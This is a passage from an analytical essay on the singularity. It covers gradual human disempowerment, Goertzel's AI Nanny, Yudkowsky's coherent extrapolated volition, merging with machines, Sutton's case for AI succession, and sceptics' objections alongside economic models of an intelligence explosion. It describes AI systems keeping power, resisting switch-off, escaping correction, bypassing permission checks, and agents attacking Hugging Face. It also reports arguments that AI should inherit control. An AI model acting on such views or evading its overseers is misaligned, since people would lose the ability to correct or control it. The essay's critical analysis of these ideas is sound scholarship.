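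The company with a new AI system to deploy could go the same way. At first its AI only collects test results for the board, then it summarizes them, and later it recommends a decision. After fifty good recommendations, the board looks only at the cases the AI flags, and the engineers who used to run the tests move to other work. The board can still overrule the AI, but nobody is left who could give it a reason to. Together these steps come close to a handover, though no single step was one.

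In a whole society the loss could be permanent. People would have no labour to withhold, and AI-run police could stop protests before they began. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people live in comfort but have no say in where the economy or the state is going. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs. Either could happen even if every AI system did what its designers intended, so aligning individual systems is not enough. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some ways to slow the process but concede that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

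*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while firms and governments still needed people, people would keep some of their leverage. The comparison with oil states also gives some reason for hope, because Norway already had firm democratic institutions when it found oil, and it kept them. Institutions that people build in time can apparently survive when the state needs its citizens less, though even Norway has never had to manage without its citizens' work.

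### The AI Nanny

A guardian AI protects people from dangers that they could not handle in time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for a mild version of this idea. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, describes the night in 2023 when early results convinced him that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he calls defence against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Such models would secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protections. Pachocki adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

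His guardian would not govern anyone, but it would have to act faster than people can approve its actions. Every developer can also make the same argument about its rivals, and if each trains a stronger model to defend against the others' models, the danger grows along with the defence.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) goes much further. He assumes that nobody can halt technology, that it lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, and that people are becoming less able to watch for the danger. A superintelligence that reliably shared human values would solve the problem, but nobody knows how to build one. He thinks a more limited machine would be much easier to build and could keep order while people work out what kind of singularity they want.

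Limited is a relative term. The Nanny would be as far above humans as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and command of a huge force of robots. Goertzel would give it these goals, among others:

- to leave its own goals alone and not to raise its intelligence rapidly;
- to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity;
- to prevent any technology that would threaten its work;
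- to avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance;
- to consider suggestions from thoughtful people that it may be misreading its goals;
- to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

The Nanny would forbid a company to release a dangerous new AI system, and the company would have nowhere to appeal. The majority's opinion would count only through the Nanny's estimate of it. Critics could make suggestions, but Goertzel admits that the machine might misread even the instruction to be open-minded. The ban on threatening technologies would presumably cover anything people invented to switch the Nanny off. Power would not return to people at the end, because the Nanny's last goal is to hand it to a more powerful AI. This doesn't fit Goertzel's choice of the word "nanny", which suggests someone who leaves when the children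 have grown up. His academic paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a version that holds off the singularity forever.

The values the Nanny serves depend on who installs it. Goertzel sees two ways this could happen. Either one party imposes the Nanny on everyone else without asking, or the most powerful governments cooperate far more than they do today. In the first case, the Nanny would guard against whatever that party considers dangerous. In the second, governments that trusted one another enough to install a Nanny could probably agree on a treaty instead, which would be much easier to amend. Goertzel would answer that human inspectors cannot keep up with the technology. That is a good reason to give inspectors AI tools, but a much weaker reason to give a machine command of the robots.

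Muehlhauser and Salamon largely rejected the claim that the Nanny would be easier to build. As GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI* summarizes their objection, building a safe Nanny requires solving most of the same problems as building a safe superintelligence. In reply to a similar complaint, Goertzel said that the Nanny would not rewrite itself, so its builders would not have to keep its goals stable during rewrites. That does remove one very hard problem, but the builders would still have to state the goals correctly and make sure that the machine had adopted them, and they could not easily correct a mistake in a machine more capable than they were.

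The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems tend to seek resources and power whatever their goals are. Goertzel replied that this applied only to systems that compete with rivals of similar strength. He overlooked that the Nanny would begin with most of the power in the world. It would not need to seek more, but almost any goal would give it a reason to keep what it had.

### Acting on what people would want

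In 2004 Yudkowsky, who now campaigns for a halt, was planning a superintelligence. He did not want its programmers to write their own morality into it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) explains his alternative with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box A Fred's "decision" and says his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose that box if he knew the facts.

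Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI works out what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had grown up together for longer. It acts only where the answers agree. Yudkowsky describes three things that weaken an answer. "Spread" is uncertainty in the prediction, "muddle" is contradiction among a person's wishes, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today. Strength of feeling also counts, so a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent.

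A warning would need much less support than a plan. Yudkowsky imagines humanity's distant, wiser selves valuing cheesecake hugely, for reasons nobody alive can follow. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. Later in the essay he comes to doubt that such rules belong in the starting design, because they might make that design too hard to improve.

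Under the earlier rules, the AI in the deployment example would try to predict what humanity would think of the new system if people fully understood it. It would need wider agreement to go ahead than to obey a clear "stop". If the answer was too chaotic to predict, the AI would ask a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in an orderly way rather than guess.

Yudkowsky meant the scheme as a first step that could replace itself with whatever arrangement people turned out to want. He also expected it to become something like direct voting once people were wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. He therefore denied that humanity would be handing its destiny to an outside god.

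Living people, however, could hardly overrule it. The essay considers a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. Yudkowsky was unsure whether this would help, because any good future will contain something that horrifies people today, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800. Rejecting every outcome that horrified the judge would therefore block moral progress, but the judge would be no safeguard if that horror were always dismissed.

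Yudkowsky took the question of whose values the machine serves more seriously than Goertzel did. He asked what he would advise terrorists who were building a superintelligence and honestly did not want to ruin the future. He would tell them not to trust their present opinions and to include all of humanity in the extrapolation, so he resolved to do the same. The rule is fair, but it leaves the programmers with many choices, such as who counts as a person, what counts as knowing more and how people influence one another as they learn. Yudkowsky conceded that chance could lead differently educated versions of the same person to write different AIs, and that the programmers' choices might have a huge effect on humanity's destiny.

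The proposal also changes what consent means. Yudkowsky accepted that among people, a refusal settles the matter. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody else should claim to be carrying out that person's true will. He exempted the AI from this rule because the rule exists to guard against human errors and the human urge to meddle. The exemption makes sense only if the AI is far better than people at predicting what they would want if they were wiser. That would be hard to confirm, because people do not yet have those wishes.

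### Merging with machines

Kurzweil's merger would avoid the question of whether to trust AI, because no separate AI would be left to take over. Elon Musk gives a similar reason for Neuralink, the company he co-founded to develop brain implants. He thinks people can stay relevant only with a link to computers that is much faster than speech and typing.

Merging with machines has had support among researchers who take the risks seriously. Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed responses to the danger from AGI and counted merging among the most promising medium-term proposals, alongside regulation and confinement. For the long term, Yampolskiy preferred two other approaches, building an AI that learns human values or one with a human-like mind.

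Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher, explained why a merger might not last. According to Goertzel, he pointed out that known physical laws would allow a grain of sand to compute many orders of magnitude more than the whole human race does now, so the human part of a combined mind would soon become irrelevant. If the two parts start out equal and the machine part doubles every year while the brain stays the same, the brain supplies less than a thousandth of the total computing power after ten years.

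The human part may still be deciding despite these proportions, just as a driver supplies a tiny fraction of a car's power and still chooses where it goes. A better test is whether the decision would change if the person's own judgement were different. For example, a member of the company's board who has such an implant might feel sure that the new AI system is safe. If the advice had come on paper, she could have slept on it or asked somebody else. But the conviction feels like her own, and neither she nor her colleagues can easily tell which part of her mind produced it, or whether she controls the machine or is only announcing its conclusions.

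She could have the implant removed, but after years of relying on it for memory and reasoning, losing it would be more like an injury than a change of adviser. Other people would never want an implant. Goertzel would like to make several copies of himself, some of which would fuse with powerful AI while others stayed much as he is now, and he wants anyone who prefers to remain a "legacy human" to be free to do so. In a world run by merged minds, that freedom would last only as long as the merged minds respected it, so for people who had not merged, the partner would in practice be a guardian or a successor.

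### Letting AI inherit the future

The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed the idea of machines replacing people. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would outgrow their parents as children do. De Garis called this kind of view "Cosmist". A Cosmist sees no reason to regret that people disappear if their AI successors are more intelligent and creative, and perhaps more ethical and loving.

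Richard Sutton is its best-known defender today. He helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards that its actions bring. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons why AI or technologically augmented humans will inevitably succeed people as they are now:

1. No government or organization speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
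2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four reasons. The fourth is less certain than it sounds. It fits the relation between humans and other animals, but the cleverest people seldom rule other people, because power also depends on laws, armies and property. The first reason explains why stopping would be hard, but doesn't show that it's impossible.

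Inevitability would not make succession good, and Sutton gives separate reasons to welcome it. He considers the designed mind one of the great stages of the universe, after dust, stars and life, and thinks people should be proud to produce it. He also thinks humanity's record is poor enough to make change attractive. In *The future of AI*, he opposes centralized control based on fear and prefers decentralized cooperation. NUS News reports that he expects superintelligent agents to take several decades to arrive and called the outcome an "unalloyed good". He told Patel, more cautiously, that succession could also turn out badly.

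Patel objected that kinship doesn't guarantee good values, since the Nazis were human and people would be alarmed to hear that the next generation would be Nazis. He wanted to give AI sound values, as parents do with children, without planning its whole life. Daniel Faggella likewise asks what would make an AI a "worthy successor". His podcast interview with Sutton, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, takes its title from Sutton's side of the argument. Sutton told Patel that most people have no influence over nuclear weapons or even their own governments. If so, that is a reason to give people more influence, and they would have even less if nobody needed their work or obedience.

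Sutton also makes a moral argument. According to Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he said that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. This argument deserves an answer if such systems can have experiences or interests, which nobody yet knows. But people can owe a being decent treatment without having to give it control of their future. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss rights for AI systems that fall well short of letting them rule, such as the right to refuse torture or to earn wages. They also note that giving each AI one vote would hand most political power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest.

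Sutton himself told Patel that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. That condition is very demanding, because a person can decline a brain implant but cannot decline to live in a world where AI systems hold the power. Objections must therefore be able to affect the change before it is complete. Most people currently seem to object, since about 8 in 10 Americans want their government to keep AI under human control. People would also have to consent to the systems that come after the first AI successor, because that AI would decide whether to deploy the next one without asking them, and they would have no say over any that follow.

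## The case that no singularity is coming

Sutton, who wants people to welcome a superintelligent successor, and Yudkowsky, who wants governments to forbid one, both assume that somebody could build it. Sceptics doubt this, or doubt that AI would surpass people suddenly and by improving itself, which is what would make it so hard to control. If they are right, humanity faces no single transition, and drastic plans such as Goertzel's AI Nanny lose much of their justification.

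### Chalmers's argument

Many academic critics attack the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the argument. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) set out Good's reasoning as premises so that opponents would have to say which one they reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

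1. There will be AI before long, meaning within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
4. So there will be AI++.

Each line of the argument holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban.

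Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. Some philosophers object that a simulated brain would not understand anything. Chalmers replies that his argument concerns only behaviour, because a machine that acts superintelligently will transform the world whether or not it has a mind.

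The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. People already produce human-level intelligence by having children, but Chalmers notes that getting better at reproduction does not make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent either. Programs and learning methods, however, can nearly always be improved, so an AI built with them would probably soon have a better successor.

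The third premise relies on what Chalmers calls the "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designers. Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail, with a 10 per cent gain leading to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The gains never stop, but their combined effect stays below 22 per cent. In a commentary on the article, the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2012) summed up the premise as a simple induction, in which intelligence of any degree n leads to degree n+1. The halving example shows that this induction is weak, because there can always be a next step even as the gains shrink towards zero.

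Chalmers finds a singularity plausible and thinks a lack of will is the most likely obstacle. Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy told him that the US government would not prevent AI+, because a ban would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first.

### Thorstad's five objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) concentrates on the third premise in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He denies that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which is a stronger claim than that AI progress will speed up sharply.

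He first argues that such growth is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth usually slows. In 1960, a famous model extended the curve of world population and projected an infinite number of people by 2026, but growth slowed. One reader of *Summary*, an outline of Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that economic growth has sped up over the very long run, so expecting it to keep speeding up is not extraordinary. Both arguments extrapolate from something other than AI, so neither is strong without evidence about AI itself.

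Thorstad's second objection directly challenges the proportionality thesis. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, just as the easy fish in a pond are caught first. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines will not remove this difficulty, because it lies in the supply of ideas. He wrote on his blog that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, the pace must slow. The same reader pointed out that this does not follow, because the number of researchers may grow faster than the difficulty.

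Suppose each doubling of AI's ability takes 50 per cent more research than the one before, but also doubles the amount of research that AI systems do per month. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the one before, it takes 50 per cent longer than the last, and progress slows. Returns diminish in both cases, so the strength of the objection depends on measurements of how quickly the research needed for each doubling grows compared with the research AI systems can do.

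The third argument is about bottlenecks. If people can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. This is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence could follow within days. But research running ten times faster would produce a decade of AI progress in a year, and people who fear losing control of AI need not assume anything faster.

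The fourth objection, physical limits, applies to the later stages of the growth in the third premise. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers had already accepted that physics sets limits, but argued that there is little reason to think the human brain is close to them. Thorstad does not show that it is. He argues that growth slows while engineers look for a way around each limit.

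Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains. However, this result depends on the scale used to measure performance. On chess's Elo scale, every 400 points gained multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers had admitted that his argument can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another, and the same is true of Thorstad's objection to it.

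Thorstad is most convincing on the evidence for fast growth. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with the example of Turing, whose abilities differed only slightly from an average person's but who helped invent the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. It also doesn't show that intelligence made the difference, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent and still unable to design a computer.

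Bostrom instead calculates the speed at which intelligence grows by dividing the design effort that goes into a system, adjusted for quality, by "recalcitrance", the effort that each further unit of intelligence requires. If the AI does all the work and its effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on how recalcitrance changes.

| Effort needed for each further unit of intelligence | How intelligence grows |
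|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to the intelligence already reached | By the same amount each month |
| Stays the same | Exponentially |
| Falls in proportion to the intelligence already reached | To infinity in finite time |

Bostrom's illustration assumes that each further gain in intelligence takes less effort, so that intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He justified this with Moore's law, assuming that computers had kept doubling in power on roughly constant effort. But according to the economists Thorstad cites, the effort needed to keep the doublings going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad clearly has the stronger argument here, though the history of chips is weak evidence about how hard it is to find better AI software.

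Another reader of the summary asked why the growth has to be sustained, when a few days of explosion might be enough. The answer was that a short burst would resemble population growth since 1800, which was impressive but no break in history. The reader replied that the break comes when humans are no longer the smartest agents and no longer control their own fate. On the question of who is in control, the reader is right, because a system can escape human correction long before it is a thousand times as intelligent as a person. Thorstad's objections do not rule this out.

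### Is intelligence one quantity?

Other sceptics reject Thorstad's assumption that intelligence can be measured on a scale, which it must be if we are to speak of doubling it. Many psychologists believe that a general factor lies behind human test scores, but others, such as the statistician Cosma Shalizi, consider it a statistical artefact. Even if it is real in humans, it may not exist in machines. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, complained that Chalmers had refused in a talk to define "AI", "AI+" and "AI++". Chalmers's published article does define them, but its comparison with a mouse doesn't specify what to measure.

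The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills over some range of tasks, given what it already knows. A system could therefore be brilliant over one range and poor over another. Chollet also wrote an essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", to which MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, responded with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

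Chalmers responds by dropping the word "intelligence". His argument needs only an ability that helps a system create systems with more of that ability, and programming is a plausible candidate. Other abilities then grow if they are linked to it. He thinks scientific ability is more likely to be linked to it than happiness is, and suspects that wisdom may grow more slowly than the ability to calculate. A system that excels at programming could also build separate systems for whatever it does badly.

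LeCun's complaint that no car can drive itself in all conditions therefore doesn't rule out AI doing AI research quickly. But uneven ability still matters a great deal to anyone who wants AI to guide the transition, because a system far better than people at designing AI may be no better than they are at judging what is good for them.

### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which they are turning into a book, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute that AI will transform society quickly. They accept that it may change the world as much as electricity did, and they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too.

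They divide a technology's progress into three stages, invention, innovation and diffusion, which Jotwell, a journal of scholarly reviews, illustrates with legal work. Invention is making a better language model, innovation is building a legal research tool on top of it, and diffusion is persuading law firms to adopt the tool. Most of what generative AI has achieved so far belongs to the first stage. In slides with the same title as the essay, Narayanan adds that there is a big gap between models and products, and that tests of a model don't show whether the products are useful.

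In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a companion to the essay. As daily.dev's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* summarizes it, people can get access to an AI tool at once but need a long time to work it into what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why they find little middle ground with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. The two sides disagree about what causes social change, so Narayanan and Kapoor can regard a new model as preliminary when the other side considers it decisive.

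This argument does not dispute Chalmers's premises, but holds that his conclusion would take longer to matter than people think. If it is right, who is in control would not be settled at a single moment. Law firms, hospitals and ministries would each decide how far to rely on AI, and could change their minds. That would make mistakes easier to correct, although Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control through a series of separate decisions like these.

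In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that a gradual start does not prove that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Slow institutions also offer little protection in two cases. An AI company can use its own new model for research almost at once, without waiting for other institutions, such as law firms, to adopt it. And an attack does not depend on its victims adopting anything, so slow diffusion did not stop OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face.

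### A religious story in technical dress

Some critics think the singularity owes its appeal to something much older than computers. In 2008 the scholar Robert Geraci published an article on "apocalyptic AI", which describes the paradise that Moravec and Kurzweil expect from robots and AI. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, extends the comparison to people who expect disaster. Stories about the end of the world, Thelot writes, usually have six parts, and all of them have counterparts in stories about AI:

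- the world is fallen (human bodies and minds are flawed);
- a prophet warns of what is coming (superintelligence);
- a time of suffering follows (people lose their jobs and society is in upheaval);
- humanity's survival hangs in the balance (the AI may be misaligned);
- a saviour steps in (the researcher who solves alignment);
- paradise begins (abundance, and perhaps life without a body).

In Thelot's comparison with the Book of Revelation, a superintelligence that feigns kindness corresponds to the Antichrist. The comparison raises a good question about who gets to be saved, since only those who can afford it would upload their minds or leave the planet. Some enthusiasts use similar language themselves. Henry Farrell and Shalizi, quoted in beSpacific's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), note that the investor Marc Andreessen called AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone".

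Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties", but a story can follow an ancient pattern and still be true. One of Thelot's own examples of the pattern is an asteroid that scientists divert at the last second, and asteroids do hit the Earth. The comparison also groups people who hope for a machine paradise with people like Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to stop the catastrophe and do not see it as a necessary step towards anything. The religious reading helps to explain why the idea spreads so easily, and it is a reason to distrust one's own excitement or dread. But it doesn't address any of Chalmers's premises, so people who believe a singularity is coming can accept most of it.

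### The record of predictions

Believers have often been wrong about dates. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000. In 1993 Vinge expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023, though his outer limit of 2030 has not passed. Chalmers lists Yudkowsky's 1996 prediction of a singularity by 2021, which Yudkowsky later disowned, and Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2030. He warns that AI researchers who pioneer a method have repeatedly promised too much, and that people should revise their beliefs in response to these failures.

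The failed predictions are a strong reason to doubt anyone who confidently names a year, but a much weaker reason to doubt the idea of an intelligence explosion. Good predicted an explosion once a machine could design better machines than people can, so the decades without such a machine do not test his claim.

Sceptics have also made predictions that now look doubtful. Hubert Dreyfus in 1972 and Roger Penrose in 1994 argued that no computer could ever reproduce human thinking. Computers still may not reproduce all of it, but by 2026 they were holding conversations, writing software and working on research tasks for hours, so the claim that they never will looks much less safe. Chalmers, who was not a sceptic, wrote in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms and that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. He could still be right, since that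 period ends in 2040, but few people would now call it bold to forecast human-level AI by then.

In late November 2025, El Louadi wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that no AI system had ever shown sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement. He wrote that experiments had produced modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two, and that human researchers had conceived every major advance since 2023.

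Taken literally, the claim was still consistent with the laboratories' 2026 reports, since OpenAI's agents left nearly all the high-level planning to people. But El Louadi also concluded that progress depended entirely on resources that humans control. This broader conclusion was out of date within a year if Amodei was right in September 2026 that AI's own help was the main reason for its faster progress. Amodei runs one of the companies concerned, so his statement is not independent confirmation.

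El Louadi's evidence was also weaker than he believed. One of his graphs shows model error falling smoothly, but he calculated the curve from the growth in computing power with a fixed formula, which cannot produce the sudden break that an explosion would cause. Another shows that yearly gains on a test called MMLU shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending rose. But scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

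### If AI did all the research

Full automation would refute El Louadi's claim that people control every stage, and the argument from slow adoption would not apply inside the AI companies. Thorstad's point about the pond would still hold, because new ideas would be as hard to find as before. Some bottlenecks would disappear, such as the time people take to read results and choose the next experiment, but the experiments would still take time.

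Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, offers a simple model of that last constraint. A researcher repeatedly picks a hypothesis to test, and a fraction r of the available hypotheses are useful. The researcher recognizes a useful one with probability β and otherwise picks at random, so the chance of a useful pick is β + (1 − β)r. If a tenth of the hypotheses are useful, a perfect researcher (β = 1) succeeds every time and an ordinary one (β = 0.1) succeeds 19 per cent of the time, so the perfect researcher searches about five times faster. This advantage grows as useful hypotheses become rarer, but it never exceeds a factor of ten.

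In Luuk's simulations, a perfect researcher needed about 9 units of time to finish when tests were digital, and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long, as it might in a physical laboratory. This limit on speed follows from assuming that intelligence helps only in choosing among tests, which people who expect a singularity would reject. A cleverer researcher might also invent quicker tests or learn more from each one. Still, Luuk gives a good reason to expect medicine and engineering to lag behind software even after a breakthrough in AI. He accepts that the limit is weakest in purely digital work, which includes most AI research.

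People can also create bottlenecks on purpose. When Luuk made his digital agents wait for permission at certain points, the advantage of a superintelligent agent over an ordinary one fell from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold, because the faster agent lost proportionally more time. This works only as long as the agent cannot get around the requirement, and the attack on Hugging Face suggests that it might.

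## Does AI that improves AI speed itself up?

AI already improves AI a little. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) mentions AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that discovered better algorithms and so cut the time needed to train language models by 1 per cent. It would take 69 such cuts to halve the training time, and Thorstad would expect each one to be harder to find than the last. Progress will keep speeding up only if each gain increases AI systems' ability to find later gains by more than the difficulty of finding them rises. Economists can put these two effects into one short equation, and since 2025 several have tried to measure which is stronger.

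### The growth equation

Let A stand for the capability of AI on some agreed scale. The simplest models of an intelligence explosion assume that it grows like this:

dA/dt = k × A^r

The left-hand side is how fast capability is rising at a given moment. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. If r is 0, there is no feedback, and capability rises by the same amount each year. If r is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed at which it rises, which gives exponential growth. If r is more than 1, doubling capability more than doubles that speed. The table starts from A = 1 and sets k to 1 per year.

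| Exponent | Capability after t years | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 | t = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| r = 1 | e^t | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| r = 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 2 | 10 | 100 |

With r = 2, capability reaches infinity after exactly one year, which is a mathematical singularity. Every exponent above 1 eventually leads to one, but with r = 1.1 it takes ten years. After 0.9 years, capability with r = 1.1 is only 2.6, compared with 2.5 for exponential growth. Someone who watched only the first year could hardly tell the two growth patterns apart, even with far better measurements than anyone has of AI.

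In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI system to reach infinite capability. The equation may still describe progress well over an enormous range of capability before progress reaches some limit.

### Where the exponent comes from

Several recent papers derive r from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

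dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating some of one another's work when they work at the same time. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make only 1.6 times as much progress. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, the percentage growth that a given number of researchers can achieve falls by about 30 per cent each time technology doubles.

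With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β. That is less than 1, so growth is slower than exponential. AI changes this because it can also supply the researchers. Suppose that AI can do everything a human researcher does, and let A measure how efficiently it uses computing power. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. With C as the amount of computing power, the workforce L is C × A, and Jones's equation becomes:

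dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays the same, this is the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. So r is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when λ/β is above 1. For example, if λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, then λ/β is 1.4, r is 1.2, and growth accelerates.

Many papers report λ/β instead of the exponent, and some confusingly call it r as well. This ratio is the return to research, the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total amount of research doubles. In the discussion of Thorstad's objections, each doubling took 50 per cent more research than the one before in one case and three times as much in the other. These correspond to returns of about 1.7 and 0.6.

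Ord points out that this derivation describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, because the company gets ever more AI researchers of the same ability. He regards it as a lower bound on what might happen, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Why infinity requires ever shorter rounds

Ord also retells an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave in 1985. AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes them two years. Since they run on these computers, they now think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, and by then the speed is infinite.

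Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make new chips. The first four doublings happen as before, after 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 years. The fifth then takes three months instead of six weeks and arrives at the end of year four, when computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on, their speed doubles four times a year, or 16-fold annually. This is extremely fast, but it is ordinary exponential growth and never reaches infinity.

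Ord proves a general version of this. The growth equation treats feedback as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds, each of which takes some generation time. Reaching infinity by a given date takes infinitely many rounds before that date, so the generation time has to shrink quickly towards zero. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, do not shrink quickly enough, because their total length grows without limit. The gains must also add up without limit, but they can stay the same size or even get a little smaller each time.

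If rounds of improvement stay long, capability remains finite at every date, however large the gains. With r = 2, the continuous equation gives infinite capability after one year. If the same feedback instead works in yearly rounds, each of which adds the square of the current capability, then capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth year. This is much faster than exponential growth.

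Ord therefore concludes that growth faster than exponential does not, by default, have a mathematical singularity. Economists can easily miss this kind of growth because every exponent above 1 in their equation leads to infinity. Kurzweil, the person most associated with the singularity, had also doubted infinite growth, finding it hard to explain how people could get infinite knowledge "from a finite world". He preferred an equation in which capability, A, grows at a rate proportional to A × log A. This gives doubly exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially, but no mathematical singularity.

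The conclusion depends on a minimum generation time, which Ord considers very likely but cannot prove. Some rounds can already take only seconds, as when an AI agent rewrites the software around itself, such as its instructions and tools. But this changes only a small part of what makes a system capable, so the gains should soon run out if nothing else improves. Designing a better training process takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology would take decades. Ord expects generation times to fall from human towards machine speed. Growth would be faster than exponential during that fall, then settle into a much steeper exponential, and finally level off as AI approaches some limit.

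Ord's result also makes an explosion harder to recognize. Some measure of AI could grow by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after, and so on forever without a mathematical singularity, though many readers of the economic literature would conclude from those figures that it was heading for infinity. He thinks companies should have to report their generation times, which would reveal more than capability doubling times.

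### What past research suggests

Nobody can yet observe AI systems doing all the research, so economists estimate λ/β from the work of human researchers, comparing how fast software improved in some field with how fast research effort grew. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use such estimates to ask what would happen once AI could do all AI research, if computing power stayed fixed. They define a "software intelligence explosion" as progress that keeps accelerating under these conditions, which is a stricter standard than a sharp speed-up that might be temporary.

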